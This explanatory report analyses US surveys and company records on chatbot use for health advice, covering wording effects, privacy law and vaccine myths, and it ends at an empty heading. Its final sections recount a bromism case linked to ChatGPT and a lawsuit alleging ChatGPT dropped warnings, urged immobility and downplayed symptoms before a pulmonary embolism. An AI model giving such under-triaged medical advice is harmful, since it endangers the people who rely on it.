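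The same poll asked about four false claims about vaccines, and some of the results look bad for AI. One claim was that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines have been proven to cause autism, an idea that goes back to a retracted study from the 1990s. KFF found that 35% of adults who used AI for health advice at least weekly thought this was probably or definitely true, compared with 20% of those who never did. About a fifth of adults were weekly users and two fifths never used AI for health, so both groups were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap.

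Weekly users were also more likely to believe that measles vaccines are more dangerous than measles and that mRNA vaccines can change DNA. KFF reports no such link for the fourth claim, that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. Belief in any of these claims was usually tentative. Among all adults, for example, 22% said the autism claim was probably true and only 4% said it was definitely true.

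KFF says the link between vaccine myths and the use of AI or social media remained after it controlled for factors like age, race and ethnicity, education and partisanship. Controlling for these factors in effect means comparing frequent users and non-users of similar age, education and so on, so the link is unlikely to exist only because, say, younger people both use AI more and know less about measles.

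But it leaves out anything the researchers didn't control for. One possible factor is whether people have a doctor to ask. The 16% of adults without a provider they trusted to answer health questions were more likely to believe vaccine myths, and they may also be more inclined to ask a chatbot. KFF doesn't list this among the controls for its AI analysis. It doesn't list social media use either, which had an even stronger link with the autism claim. Among weekly users, 37% thought the claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 16% of people who never used social media for health. If many weekly AI users are also on social media every week, they could have picked up the claim there.

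Existing doubts about vaccines could also lead people to use chatbots. A parent who already suspects that doctors are hiding something about vaccines, for example, has a reason to look for answers elsewhere. KFF didn't ask what people had asked chatbots about vaccines or what the chatbots had replied. Its results are compatible with AI spreading these myths, correcting them among people who would otherwise believe them even more strongly, or having no effect.

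### Privacy and uploaded records

In KFF's March poll, 77% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of personal medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who had used AI for health advice, or 13% of all adults, had uploaded such information. Among all adults under 30, 19% had done so.

Of those who had entered their own medical information, 65% were concerned about its privacy, though only a quarter were very concerned. This means about 8% of all adults, or 23 million people, shared their information despite being concerned about its privacy. That is a reasonable choice, because an uploaded lab report usually gets a more useful answer than a vague description of one, and the benefit is immediate while the risk is distant and hard to judge.

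*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which 29% of people who use chatbots for health said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one. Another 42% would be somewhat comfortable, and 26% would be not too or not at all comfortable. These answers sound more relaxed than KFF's, but the questions were worded differently, and the same person could easily be "somewhat comfortable" in one survey and "somewhat concerned" in the other.

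Older people are more reluctant to share personal health information with AI. AARP, an organization for older Americans, surveyed 1,031 adults aged 50 and over in February 2026. Among those who used AI, 41% had asked it a health question, but 11% had shared personal health documents such as test results or insurance statements. At most, then, about 27% (11/41) of those who asked a health question had shared such documents.

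AARP also found that 34% of older adults thought regulations would keep their information confidential if an AI tool described itself as "HIPAA compliant". AARP says this is incorrect.

### When HIPAA applies

Whether HIPAA protects medical information depends on who holds it. According to HHS, the federal health department, the law's "covered entities" are health plans, health care providers that handle certain standard transactions electronically, and clearinghouses that convert health data between formats. HIPAA also applies to their business associates, which are companies that handle protected information on their behalf. Other companies don't have to follow HIPAA, even if they hold a person's entire medical history.

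HIPAA applies to a chatbot company if a hospital hires it to run an assistant that handles patients' records for the hospital, because the company is then a business associate. It generally doesn't apply if a patient downloads the same records and uploads them to a chatbot they chose. HHS's *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual's request* explains that when a patient has records sent to an app that HIPAA doesn't cover, the records lose the law's protection once they arrive. The hospital must still protect its own copy, but it isn't liable if the app later has a breach.

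An automatic connection to a hospital's computer system doesn't by itself bring an app under HIPAA. According to HHS, an app developer doesn't become a business associate merely by helping patients obtain their records at their own request. The law firm Epstein Becker Green concludes that HIPAA doesn't typically apply to products sold directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT Health.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against companies that mislead consumers or treat them unfairly, which gives privacy promises some legal force. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires personal health record vendors not covered by HIPAA to tell customers and the FTC about a breach of unsecured data. If a vendor shares identifiable health information without the person's consent, that also counts as a breach. Each violation of the rule can bring a penalty of up to $53,088.

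The rule defines a personal health record as an electronic record that can draw on several sources and is managed mainly for the individual. A chatbot connected to hospital records and a fitness tracker seems to fit this definition well. It is less clear whether a single lab report pasted into an ordinary chat would count.

State laws add protections, which vary by state. The Future of Privacy Forum cites Washington's My Health My Data Act and California's medical confidentiality law, among others. It also notes that a medical record often contains information about relatives, who never agreed to share it with an AI company.

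### What happens to an upload

Where HIPAA doesn't apply, users depend heavily on the company's own terms, which can differ within a single product. For example, OpenAI promises not to train on connected records, but that promise doesn't cover a photo of a lab report uploaded to an ordinary chat.

By default, OpenAI doesn't use content from its business products, including ChatGPT for Healthcare, to improve its models. The rules on training could therefore differ for the same blood test, depending on whether a doctor or a patient puts it into ChatGPT.

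According to OpenAI's health privacy notice, users can also delete conversations and memories (details that ChatGPT retains from one conversation to the next) at any time, and can ask the company to export or delete their personal data. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said that it removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

Paubox, a company that sells secure email to health care providers, reports that when a user disconnects a medical record from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days but keeps the conversations until the user deletes them. If ChatGPT repeated a diagnosis or test result in a reply, it stays in the chat after the synced record is deleted.

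## What other surveys find, and why their figures differ

KFF asked about AI and health again about ten weeks after its March poll ended. In the new poll, conducted from 7 to 31 May 2026, 29% of 2,480 adults said they used AI tools or chatbots for health information and advice at least once a month, 31% said they did so "occasionally", and 41% said "never". So about 60% of adults reported at least some use, nearly twice the 32% in March.

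The number of people using AI for health advice almost certainly didn't jump from about 86 million to about 160 million in one spring. It is much more likely that the March and May questions measure different things. KFF had also asked the May question in June 2024, when 36% of adults reported some use. If all three figures measured the same thing, use would have fallen slightly between mid-2024 and early 2026 and then nearly doubled by May.

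### Why KFF's two figures disagree

The March question covered the past year, while the May question did not specify a time period. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a sprained ankle in 2023 and never tried it again could answer "occasionally" in May, but should have answered no in March.

The difference in reference period probably explains only a small part of the 28-point gap. Between June 2024 and May 2026, the share of adults reporting any use rose by about a point a month, which would put it at roughly 45% in March 2025. To explain the whole gap, more than half of those people (28 of the 45 points) would have had to stop asking AI about health by March 2025 and not start again for a year, while chatbots were getting better and more popular.

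The answer options probably matter more. In March, people had to say whether they had used AI. In May, KFF asked "how often, if at all", with "occasionally" as the lowest option above "never". Someone who vaguely remembers asking a chatbot about vitamins may be reluctant to say "never" but can choose "occasionally" without feeling that they are exaggerating.

The May question was also broader. In March, KFF asked about people's own physical and mental health. In May, it asked about health information and advice in general, which could include a parent's question about a child's fever or a student's question about how vaccines work.

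Changing the question nearly doubled the figure for social media, whose real use was fairly steady, and it very likely had much the same effect on the figure for AI. In March, about a third of adults had turned to social media for health information, about the same share as had turned to AI. In May, 60% said they used social media for it at least occasionally. But when KFF asked a question very similar to May's in July 2025, the figure was already 55%.

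The samples also differed. In March most respondents came from a standing panel, while in May KFF drew 1,977 people from a new random sample of addresses and reached the other 503 through prepaid phone numbers. But in the earlier comparison, Sutton and colleagues found that panel and address samples gave nearly the same answers on health questions. KFF also weighted both polls by how often people use the internet, and the shares online almost constantly were similar, at 44% of adults in March and 43% of internet users in May. The difference in samples might explain a few points of the gap, but not all 28.

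March's 32% is close to May's 29% for monthly use. The yes-or-no question may have mainly picked up people who consult AI about health fairly regularly and missed most occasional users. This is only a guess, because KFF didn't ask the same people both questions.

### The surveys side by side

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked about the subject three times between October 2025 and June 2026. It surveys its own panel, whose members it now recruits by mailing invitations to random addresses. The table compares its results with those of KFF's three polls and the West Health-Gallup survey.

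| Survey | People interviewed | What it asked | Reference period | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, June 2024 | 2,428 | How often they use AI tools or chatbots to find health information and advice | None | 17% at least monthly; 36% at all |
| Pew Research Center, 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 | How often they get health information from AI chatbots | None | 7% often or extremely often; 22% at least sometimes; 40% at all |
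| West Health-Gallup, 27 October–22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Whether they have used AI for health information or advice; also a list of topics | Past 30 days for the topics | 25%; about 40% going by the topics |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 5,119 | Whether they ever use chatbots to get medical advice | None | 20% |
| KFF, 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Whether they sought information or advice about their physical or mental health from AI tools or chatbots | Past year | 32% |
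| KFF, 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Same as June 2024 | None | 29% at least monthly; about 60% at all |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Whether they ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons | None | 34% |

Every survey in the table used a probability sample, and the margins of sampling error for the full KFF and Pew samples are 3 points or less. Chance therefore can't explain why the results range from 7% to 60%.

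Some of the spread comes from grouping the answers to a single question differently. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 182* (2026), which gives the full October results, shows that 2% of adults got health information from chatbots extremely often, 5% often, 15% sometimes and 18% rarely, while 59% never did. The reported share can be 7%, 22% or 40%, depending on whether it includes adults who did so at least often, at least sometimes or at all.

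*Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*, from the market research firm EMARKETER, used the 7% and the 59%. The Associated Press story carried by PBS used the 22%, and put Pew's "about 2 in 10" next to KFF's "about 3 in 10" from March. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, because Pew's leaves out people who rarely use chatbots for health, while KFF's includes anyone who remembered doing so even once in the past year.

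### All adults or only chatbot users

Pew's February figure of 20% also caused confusion, because ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) described it as a percentage of chatbot users rather than of all adults. About half of adults use chatbots, so if that description were right, only about 10% of all adults would ask them for medical advice.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives figures for both chatbot users and all adults. Among the 49% of adults who use chatbots, 42% use them to get medical advice, which is 20% of all adults. The 42% is easy to mistake for a share of all adults, partly because 42% of all adults use chatbots to search for information.

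The same news story reported that 56% of users are confident they can tell true from false health information from chatbots, but KFF's figure is for all adults.

### One question or a list

Pew finished its February interviews the day before KFF started the ones for its March report, yet Pew's figure was 20% and KFF's was 32%. A change in behavior can't explain that gap. Four months later Pew's figure was 34%, though the share of adults who use chatbots for anything had risen only from 49% to 51%.

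The February survey asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots "to get medical advice". Many people who ask a chatbot to explain a cholesterol result wouldn't call that medical advice, because the phrase sounds like something a doctor gives. A separate question covered diet and fitness, and 20% of adults said yes to it. Between 20% and 40% of adults had used a chatbot for at least one of these purposes, depending on how much the two groups overlapped.

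In June, Pew replaced the single item with eight, listed in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). They covered uses such as figuring out what is causing symptoms, understanding lab results and deciding whether to go to a doctor. Kikuchi and colleagues counted anyone who said yes to at least one item as a chatbot health user.

A list like this raises the total because it reminds people of things they had forgotten and gives them eight chances to say yes. Two of the items, getting health information "quickly" and getting it "at little to no cost", describe advantages of asking a chatbot almost any question. Someone who had only asked about protein powder could say yes to either. Since 28% of adults said yes to the "quickly" item, the other seven together added just 6 points to the total.

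The West Health-Gallup survey shows the same effect. On the general question, 25% of adults said they used AI for health advice, but their answers to its list of topics put the figure at about 40%.

When pollsters name a specific task, their results become much more alike. KFF's March poll and Pew's June survey covered several of the same ones:

| Use of AI or chatbots | KFF, March 2026 | Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 |
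|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 27% (including general information about a condition) | 25% |
| Treatments | 19% | 22% |
| Test results and diagnoses | 19% | 20% for lab results; 22% for a diagnosis |
| Deciding whether to see a doctor | 16% | 15% |

These figures are within about 3 points of each other, even though KFF asked about AI tools over the past year and Pew asked about chatbots with no time limit. Such close agreement would be unlikely if either sample were badly skewed compared with the other, or if the one-year limit excluded many users. The totals of 32% and 34% are also close, though partly by chance, since KFF's includes mental health and Pew's includes those two catch-all items.

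### Screening out people who don't use chatbots

Pew's figure for use fell from 40% in October to 34% in June, most likely because Pew changed how it asked the question.

In October, Pew asked everyone how often they got health information from chatbots. In June, it first asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" Only the 51% who said yes got the list of health reasons. Someone who had tried ChatGPT twice, once for a rash, might answer "rarely" to the October question but say in June that he doesn't use chatbots. There could be many people like him, since 18% of adults said "rarely" in October.

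At both KFF and Pew, more respondents counted as users when they answered on a frequency scale whose lowest option was "never" than when they answered a set of yes-or-no questions. The difference was 28 percentage points at KFF and 6 at Pew.

The screening question also limits Pew's figure for health use to at most 51% of adults, the share who said they use a chatbot for anything at all. A few weeks earlier, in May, 60% had told KFF that they use AI for health at least occasionally. Some of KFF's occasional users must not think of themselves as chatbot users, or must have had some other kind of AI in mind.

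### What counts as AI

AI search summaries are the most obvious possible explanation for the difference between KFF's and Pew Research Center's figures. KFF's phrase "AI tools or chatbots" could include these summaries, while Pew's health questions mention only chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they didn't, and 10% weren't sure. More people read these summaries than use chatbots.

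Pew's October question and KFF's May question are the closest match between the two organizations, since both used a frequency scale, had no reference period and went to all respondents. Pew found 40% reporting any use and KFF found about 60%. If use grew by a point a month, seven months of growth would account for about 7 of those 20 points. KFF's broader phrase "AI tools" could account for many of the other 13, but so could other differences. For example, KFF asked about "information and advice" and Pew only about information. Pew's respondents also rated chatbots alongside doctors, health websites and four other sources, which may have made a couple of questions to ChatGPT seem too trivial to mention.

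However, a broad definition doesn't guarantee a high figure. West Health-Gallup explicitly counts search summaries and even smartwatches, yet the figure from its general question was only 25%. People may not think of a summary they glanced at last week unless the pollster mentions it, and some never knew AI wrote it.

Smaller changes of wording seem to matter less. In June 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked some respondents about using an "artificial intelligence tool" for health and others about using a "large language model". The results were 52% and 49%, a difference within the survey's margins of error. A pollster would need over 2,100 people answering each version to distinguish a real 3-point difference from chance, and more after weighting. The similarity is still a bit surprising, because many people presumably don't know the term "large language model", though some may have guessed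 its meaning from the context.

### Who answers the surveys

Verasight doesn't recruit all of its respondents at random, which may help explain why its figures are higher than the 40% Pew found four months later. But Verasight also asked a different question, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from who was surveyed and how much from the wording.

Random selection doesn't guarantee a representative sample either, because most people who receive an invitation ignore it. According to Kikuchi and colleagues, only 12% of people responded to Pew's recruitment surveys. Of those whom Pew then invited to join its panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active by June. Of the panel members whom Pew invited in June, 86% completed the survey. Multiplying the four figures gives a response rate of about 3%.

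Pew weights its results on many characteristics, including education, religion, voting and internet use. But like KFF, it doesn't weight on interest in AI, so both organizations' figures could be too high. Their close agreement on specific tasks doesn't rule out a shared error.

KFF's and Pew Research Center's figures on AI use in general also suggest that neither survey is far out of line with the other. In KFF's March poll, 39% of adults said they actively used AI tools at least several times a week. In Pew's February survey, 34% said they used chatbots that often. KFF's question was a little broader, so one would expect about this much difference between two samples of the same population.

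### How fast use is growing

Wording affects the results so much that only a repeated question can show whether use is growing. Comparing Pew's differently worded questions in the table gives contradictory trends. Use appears to rise from 20% to 34% in the four months from February to June, but to fall from 40% to 34% in the eight months from October to June.

KFF's question about how often people use AI for health is the best guide to how use has changed. The share of adults who do so at least monthly rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026. At today's population, that is a rise from about 46 million people to 78 million. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin for the difference is about 4 points, well below the 12-point rise. The share who never use AI for health fell from 63% to 41%.

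KFF's full results show where the growth came from:

| How often adults use AI for health | June 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 6% | 7% |
| At least once a week | 7% | 13% |
| At least once a month | 4% | 9% |
| Occasionally | 19% | 31% |
| Never | 63% | 41% |

Daily use hardly changed. Half of the increase was in people who answered "occasionally", and nearly all of the rest was in weekly and monthly use. The increase seems to have come more from new users than from existing users becoming more frequent ones, though some existing users will have moved up the scale while new users replaced them lower down.

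NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found something similar when it compared its own figures a year apart. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and among first-time users. Use among older adults had more room to grow. In June 2024, KFF found that 25% of adults under 30 already used chatbots for health at least monthly, compared with 17% of all adults.

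Chatbot use in general has risen as well. Pew Research Center found that 18% of adults had "ever used" ChatGPT in July 2023, 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, when Pew asked instead whether people "ever use" it, 44% said yes. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and stopped would say yes to the older question but probably no to the newer one, so the real increase over the last year was probably at least 10 points.

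Overall chatbot use was 49% in February and 51% in June 2026, when the same question was asked both times. The increase is within the margin of error for the difference, about 2.4 points, so use may have kept growing that spring or leveled off.

### Income and education

The surveys also differ on who uses AI for health. In Pew's June survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 33% of middle-income and 28% of lower-income adults. The figures by education were 44% for college graduates, 34% for people with some college and 23% for those with a high school education or less. The 20-point gap by income and the 21-point gap by education are not much smaller than the 27-point gap between adults under 30 (44%) and those aged 65 and over (17%).

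KFF's May poll found that about three in ten adults in every income and education group used AI for health at least monthly, which suggests that income and education make little difference to use. But the summary at the top of the same report describes AI use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education. Both statements could be true if the differences were only a few points.

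The findings conflict partly because KFF's breakdown covers people who use AI for health at least monthly, while Pew's covers anyone who ever does. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's October survey, 9% of people with postgraduate degrees got health information from chatbots often or extremely often, compared with 6% of those with a high school education or less. The figures were 29% and 19% for use at least sometimes, and 49% and 35% for any use. The gap grew from 3 points to 10 and then 14 as the definition of a user became looser.

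KFF could also have missed a real education gap of about 5 points. Its high school and college groups each make up more than a third of the sample, and KFF gives margins of error of 5 points for party groups of roughly that size. The margin of error for the difference between two such groups is about 7 points.

But that doesn't explain the 21-point gap in Pew's June survey, which is much larger than the gap Pew found in October. The next table compares the two surveys. The October column adds up all the answers other than "never", so rounding could put it off by a point or so.

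| Group | Any use, October 2025 | Any of eight reasons, June 2026 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | 34% | −6 |
| College graduates | about 46% | 44% | −2 |
| Some college | 39% | 34% | −5 |
| High school or less | 35% | 23% | −12 |
| White | 32% | 29% | −3 |
| Black | 49% | 35% | −14 |
| Hispanic | 51% | 39% | −12 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 66% | 56% | −10 |
| Ages 18–29 | 50% | 44% | −6 |
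| Ages 30–49 | 48% | 40% | −8 |
| Ages 50–64 | 39% | 32% | −7 |
| Ages 65 and older | 22% | 17% | −5 |

The figure fell by 12 points, or a third, among people with no education beyond high school, but hardly changed among college graduates. The margin of error for each education group was 3 or 4 points in each survey, so the 12-point fall is very unlikely to be chance. The figure also fell far more among Black and Hispanic adults than among White adults. The drop was about the same at every age.

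It's also very unlikely that so many of these people gave up on chatbots in eight months when use was otherwise growing. More likely, the June questions missed people whom the October question had counted. The screening question could have excluded them if less educated people who occasionally get health information from a chatbot are less inclined to say they "use" one. Or the October scale may have counted too many people. Some respondents pick "rarely" over "never" without much thought, and they may be more common in some groups than others. Pew's results can't separate these explanations, because Pew changed the scale, the screening and the list at once.

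The difference between the October and June results affects how to read the claim that people who use chatbots for health are disproportionately well educated. On the October question, education made a moderate difference, and Black and Hispanic adults were about 50% more likely than White adults to use chatbots for health. On the June questions, education made a large difference, and the gap between Black and White adults was only 6 points, about the same as its margin of error.

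Income is harder to compare because KFF and Pew define it differently. KFF asks for total family income and reports groups such as under $40,000 and $90,000 or more. Pew adjusts incomes for household size and local prices, and its upper tier starts at about $155,600 for a household of three. In Pew's survey, the lower and middle tiers are only 5 points apart, so most of the income gap is between the middle and upper tiers. KFF's highest group includes many people whom Pew would call middle-income, which would make the gap look smaller in KFF's poll.

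Dilution alone probably doesn't explain the difference. If half of KFF's top group belonged in Pew's upper tier and half in its middle tier, Pew's figures would imply about 40% use in that group, compared with 28% among lower-income adults. KFF would probably have noticed a 12-point gap. Counting only monthly users would shrink the gap, perhaps to within the margin of error. But that depends on whether richer people are mostly occasional users, which neither survey's published results show.

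The surveys agree more closely about health insurance. In October, 32% of uninsured adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, compared with 21% of insured adults. The sample included 445 uninsured people, so the margin of error for this 11-point difference is about 6 points. Pasquini and colleagues found that uninsured people were still more likely to use chatbots for health after accounting for age, income and other factors. This makes it more likely that the 9-point gap in KFF's March poll (40% against 31%) is real, although it was about as large as its own margin of error. Even if richer people do use chatbots more for health, being uninsured also seems to increase use.

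## What company records and reported cases show

Surveys depend on what people remember and on what they think counts as AI. Companies that run chatbots can count conversations directly, and OpenAI and Microsoft published figures on health questions in early 2026. Court filings, a medical journal and the companies have described what happened to particular people who took a chatbot's advice.

### The 40 million daily users

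The most quoted figure is that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. It comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which appeared the same week as ChatGPT Health. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* placed them all in the United States, while Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) described them as users "globally".

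Axios was right. OpenAI gives the 40 million as part of its worldwide user base, but the mistake is easy to make because the report's subtitle is about Americans and most of its other figures are for the United States:

| What OpenAI counted | Figure | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all ChatGPT messages that are about healthcare | over 5% | Worldwide |
| Share of 800 million regular users who ask about healthcare in a given week | 1 in 4 | Worldwide |
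| People who ask about healthcare on a given day | over 40 million | Worldwide |
| Share of health conversations outside 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 7 in 10 | US |
| Messages a week about health insurance | 1.6 to 1.9 million | US |
| Messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a hospital | over 580,000 | US |

Forty million Americans would be about 15% of US adults. In KFF's May poll, only 7% said they used any AI tool for health every day.

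A quarter of 800 million is 200 million people asking about health each week. If 40 million of them ask on any given day, the average weekly user asks on about 1.4 days (40 × 7 / 200), so most ask on only one or two days a week. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cites a slightly higher weekly figure of more than 230 million from an OpenAI blog post, but that figure covers questions about "wellness" as well as health, which may explain the difference.

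OpenAI says it analyzed anonymized messages, but it doesn't explain how it sampled them, what it counted as healthcare or how often it misclassified them. The total may include messages from nursing students revising for exams and clerks drafting letters to insurers.

OpenAI presents the US figure of 7 in 10 conversations outside clinic hours as a sign that people want information when clinics are closed, but those hours, 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., cover only 9 of the day's 24. If people asked at a constant rate around the clock, 62.5% of conversations would fall outside them, or 73% if OpenAI also counted weekends as outside clinic hours, which it doesn't specify. Since people sleep for much of that time, the 70% probably does mean they ask more in their free time than during the working day. But they may also ask ChatGPT about cooking mostly in the evening, and OpenAI doesn't compare health questions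 with other topics.

OpenAI's figures for rural use are inconsistent. It reports an average of more than 580,000 messages a week from "hospital deserts" over four weeks in late 2025, but its state-by-state table of these messages, labeled as covering one month, totals only about 555,000. Either use varied about fourfold between the two periods or one of the periods is mislabeled. OpenAI also writes that Wyoming had the largest share of these messages, at 4.15%, but the table gives Wyoming 3,308 of them, or 0.6%. The 4.15% is probably the share of Wyoming's own health messages that came from hospital deserts.

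### What people ask Copilot

Microsoft's researchers explain their methods much more fully. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, excluding business and school accounts. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States. The journal Nature Health published the analysis, according to *Chatbot Health Use Reveals Personal and Practical Needs*.

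To protect privacy, the researchers didn't read the raw conversations. Software removed names, addresses and other identifying details, and a language model then wrote a short English summary of each conversation. A model also sorted the conversations into 12 categories by what the user wanted, and recorded whose health each one concerned. Similar summaries were grouped into topics. To check the sorting, clinical scientists labeled a separate sample that was available for human review. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that the human and machine labels agreed, but they don't say how often.

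General health information was the largest category, with over 40% of conversations. Nearly one in five dealt with somebody's own symptoms, test results or medical condition. The true share of these personal conversations is probably higher, because the model classified ambiguous ones as general. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may have just started taking it.

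Of the conversations about symptoms and health concerns, 33% were about new or unexpected symptoms, 15% about recurring ones and 13% about lab or imaging results. Among people who wanted help getting care, the most common request by far was to find a nearby clinic or doctor (43%).

One in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child, a parent or a partner. This adds a source of error, because a woman asking about her father's dizziness may not know what pills he takes. KFF's 32% presumably excludes such questions, since the March poll covered only people's own health.

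Questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night, while academic research and paperwork made up a larger share during the day. This is better evidence of an evening pattern than OpenAI's 7 in 10 figure, because it compares different kinds of health questions at the same hours. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that people may have more time to think about their health at night. They also caution that New Year's resolutions probably increased the number of questions about diet and exercise in January.

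### Whether the records fit the surveys

Neither company has published how many Americans ask its chatbot about health, so the records can only show whether it is plausible that about a third of adults, or 86 million people, used AI for health in a year.

Fewer people use ChatGPT for health in a week than in a year, so OpenAI's weekly figures would contradict KFF's only if they implied that more than 86 million American adults used it for health each week. Americans would then have to make up at least 37% of the 230 million weekly users worldwide, which seems unlikely because ChatGPT has so many users abroad.

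If Americans make up the same share of ChatGPT's weekly health users as they do of Copilot's health conversations (22%), then roughly 44 to 51 million of ChatGPT's 200 to 230 million users are American. In KFF's May poll, 20% of adults, or about 54 million, said they used AI for health at least weekly. The figures are surprisingly close, but this is partly luck. ChatGPT may have a different share of American users, its totals include teenagers, and KFF's figure also covers people who use other chatbots.

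The same method gives about 9 million Americans a day, whereas 7% of adults in KFF's poll, equivalent to 19 million nationwide, said they used AI for health every day. Other chatbots could account for some of the gap, and some people probably say "every day" when they mean most days.

Overall, the records are consistent with a third of adults using AI for health in a year, but also with a quarter or a half, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the people who ask one week ask again the next.

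OpenAI's report also says that three in five US adults told a survey they had used AI for their health or healthcare in the past three months, which looks much higher than KFF's result. OpenAI doesn't describe the sample, but Axios mentions a survey of ChatGPT users conducted with Knit, an AI-powered research tool. If this is the same survey, the figure is three in five ChatGPT users. Pew found in February that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, so three in five of them would be about 26% of all adults, which is well within the range of other surveys.

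Records and surveys can also give very different impressions of what people ask, even when both are accurate. In KFF's March poll, 19% of adults, or about 59% of AI health users, had asked AI to explain a test, result or diagnosis. In the Copilot data, explaining lab and imaging results accounted for under 3% of health conversations (13% of a category that made up less than a fifth of the total). Someone who has 30 health conversations in a year, one of them about a blood test, counts fully toward the KFF figure, but only one of their 30 conversations counts toward the Copilot figure.

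The records come from companies with an interest in the results. OpenAI used its figures to argue for policy changes, including a clearer route for regulators to approve AI medical devices for consumers. The Copilot researchers all work for Microsoft, and two of them, Gross and Hames, also wrote its announcement of Copilot Health. A company can choose which numbers to publish, though its interest in the results is no reason to think it made them up. The records contain the chatbot's answers, but neither company has used them to show how often the answers were right. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't see whether users sought care afterward or made better decisions.

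### Sodium bromide instead of salt

Only individual cases show what happened after a conversation. The best documented is that of a 60-year-old man in the United States, whose doctors reported it in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

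The machine that tested his blood counted bromide as chloride, so the results wrongly showed far too much chloride. A specific test for bromide later found 1,700 mg per liter of blood, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide poisoning, or bromism, was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter sedatives contained bromide, but doctors now rarely see it.

As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in the hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

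The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT, but they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now very old models. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. So ChatGPT may have correctly answered a chemistry question and the man took the answer as dietary advice, or it may have explicitly told him to eat bromide.

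It's also hard to say how much ChatGPT is to blame. The man had studied nutrition in college, distilled his own water and ate such a restrictive diet that he lacked several vitamins. He came up with the experiment himself, but he needed a substitute for chloride, and a doctor or pharmacist would almost certainly have stopped him. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the case by referring a reporter to the company's service terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

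### The pulmonary embolism lawsuit

In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, claims that ChatGPT's advice nearly killed him. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes a longer relationship with ChatGPT and quotes many of its replies. His lawyers wrote the complaint, and it presents his side of the case.

For years, Winters had bowel and prostate problems that he felt his doctors dismissed. He began asking GPT-4o about his health in 2024. When he asked that October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, told him when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. According to the complaint, such warnings became rarer as the conversations grew longer. ChatGPT offered him a treatment plan and eventually diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure.

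By mid-2025 he was having dizzy spells. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in his recliner and move little, and told him his condition would be serious only after another eight to ten episodes. On 13 July, he asked about tenderness in his groin and whether he should go to the hospital. ChatGPT called it "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs. He survived after intensive care, and his doctors reportedly said his immobility had probably caused it.

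If the quotations are accurate, the last reply was serious under-triage, advising less urgent care than Winters needed. The complaint also blames ChatGPT for the clots themselves, which is harder to prove because he was already ill and dizzy and might not have moved much without its advice. His lawyers naturally chose the worst replies from a great many messages, and the full record might include warnings that he ignored, or more bad advice. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

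### Two stories of benefit

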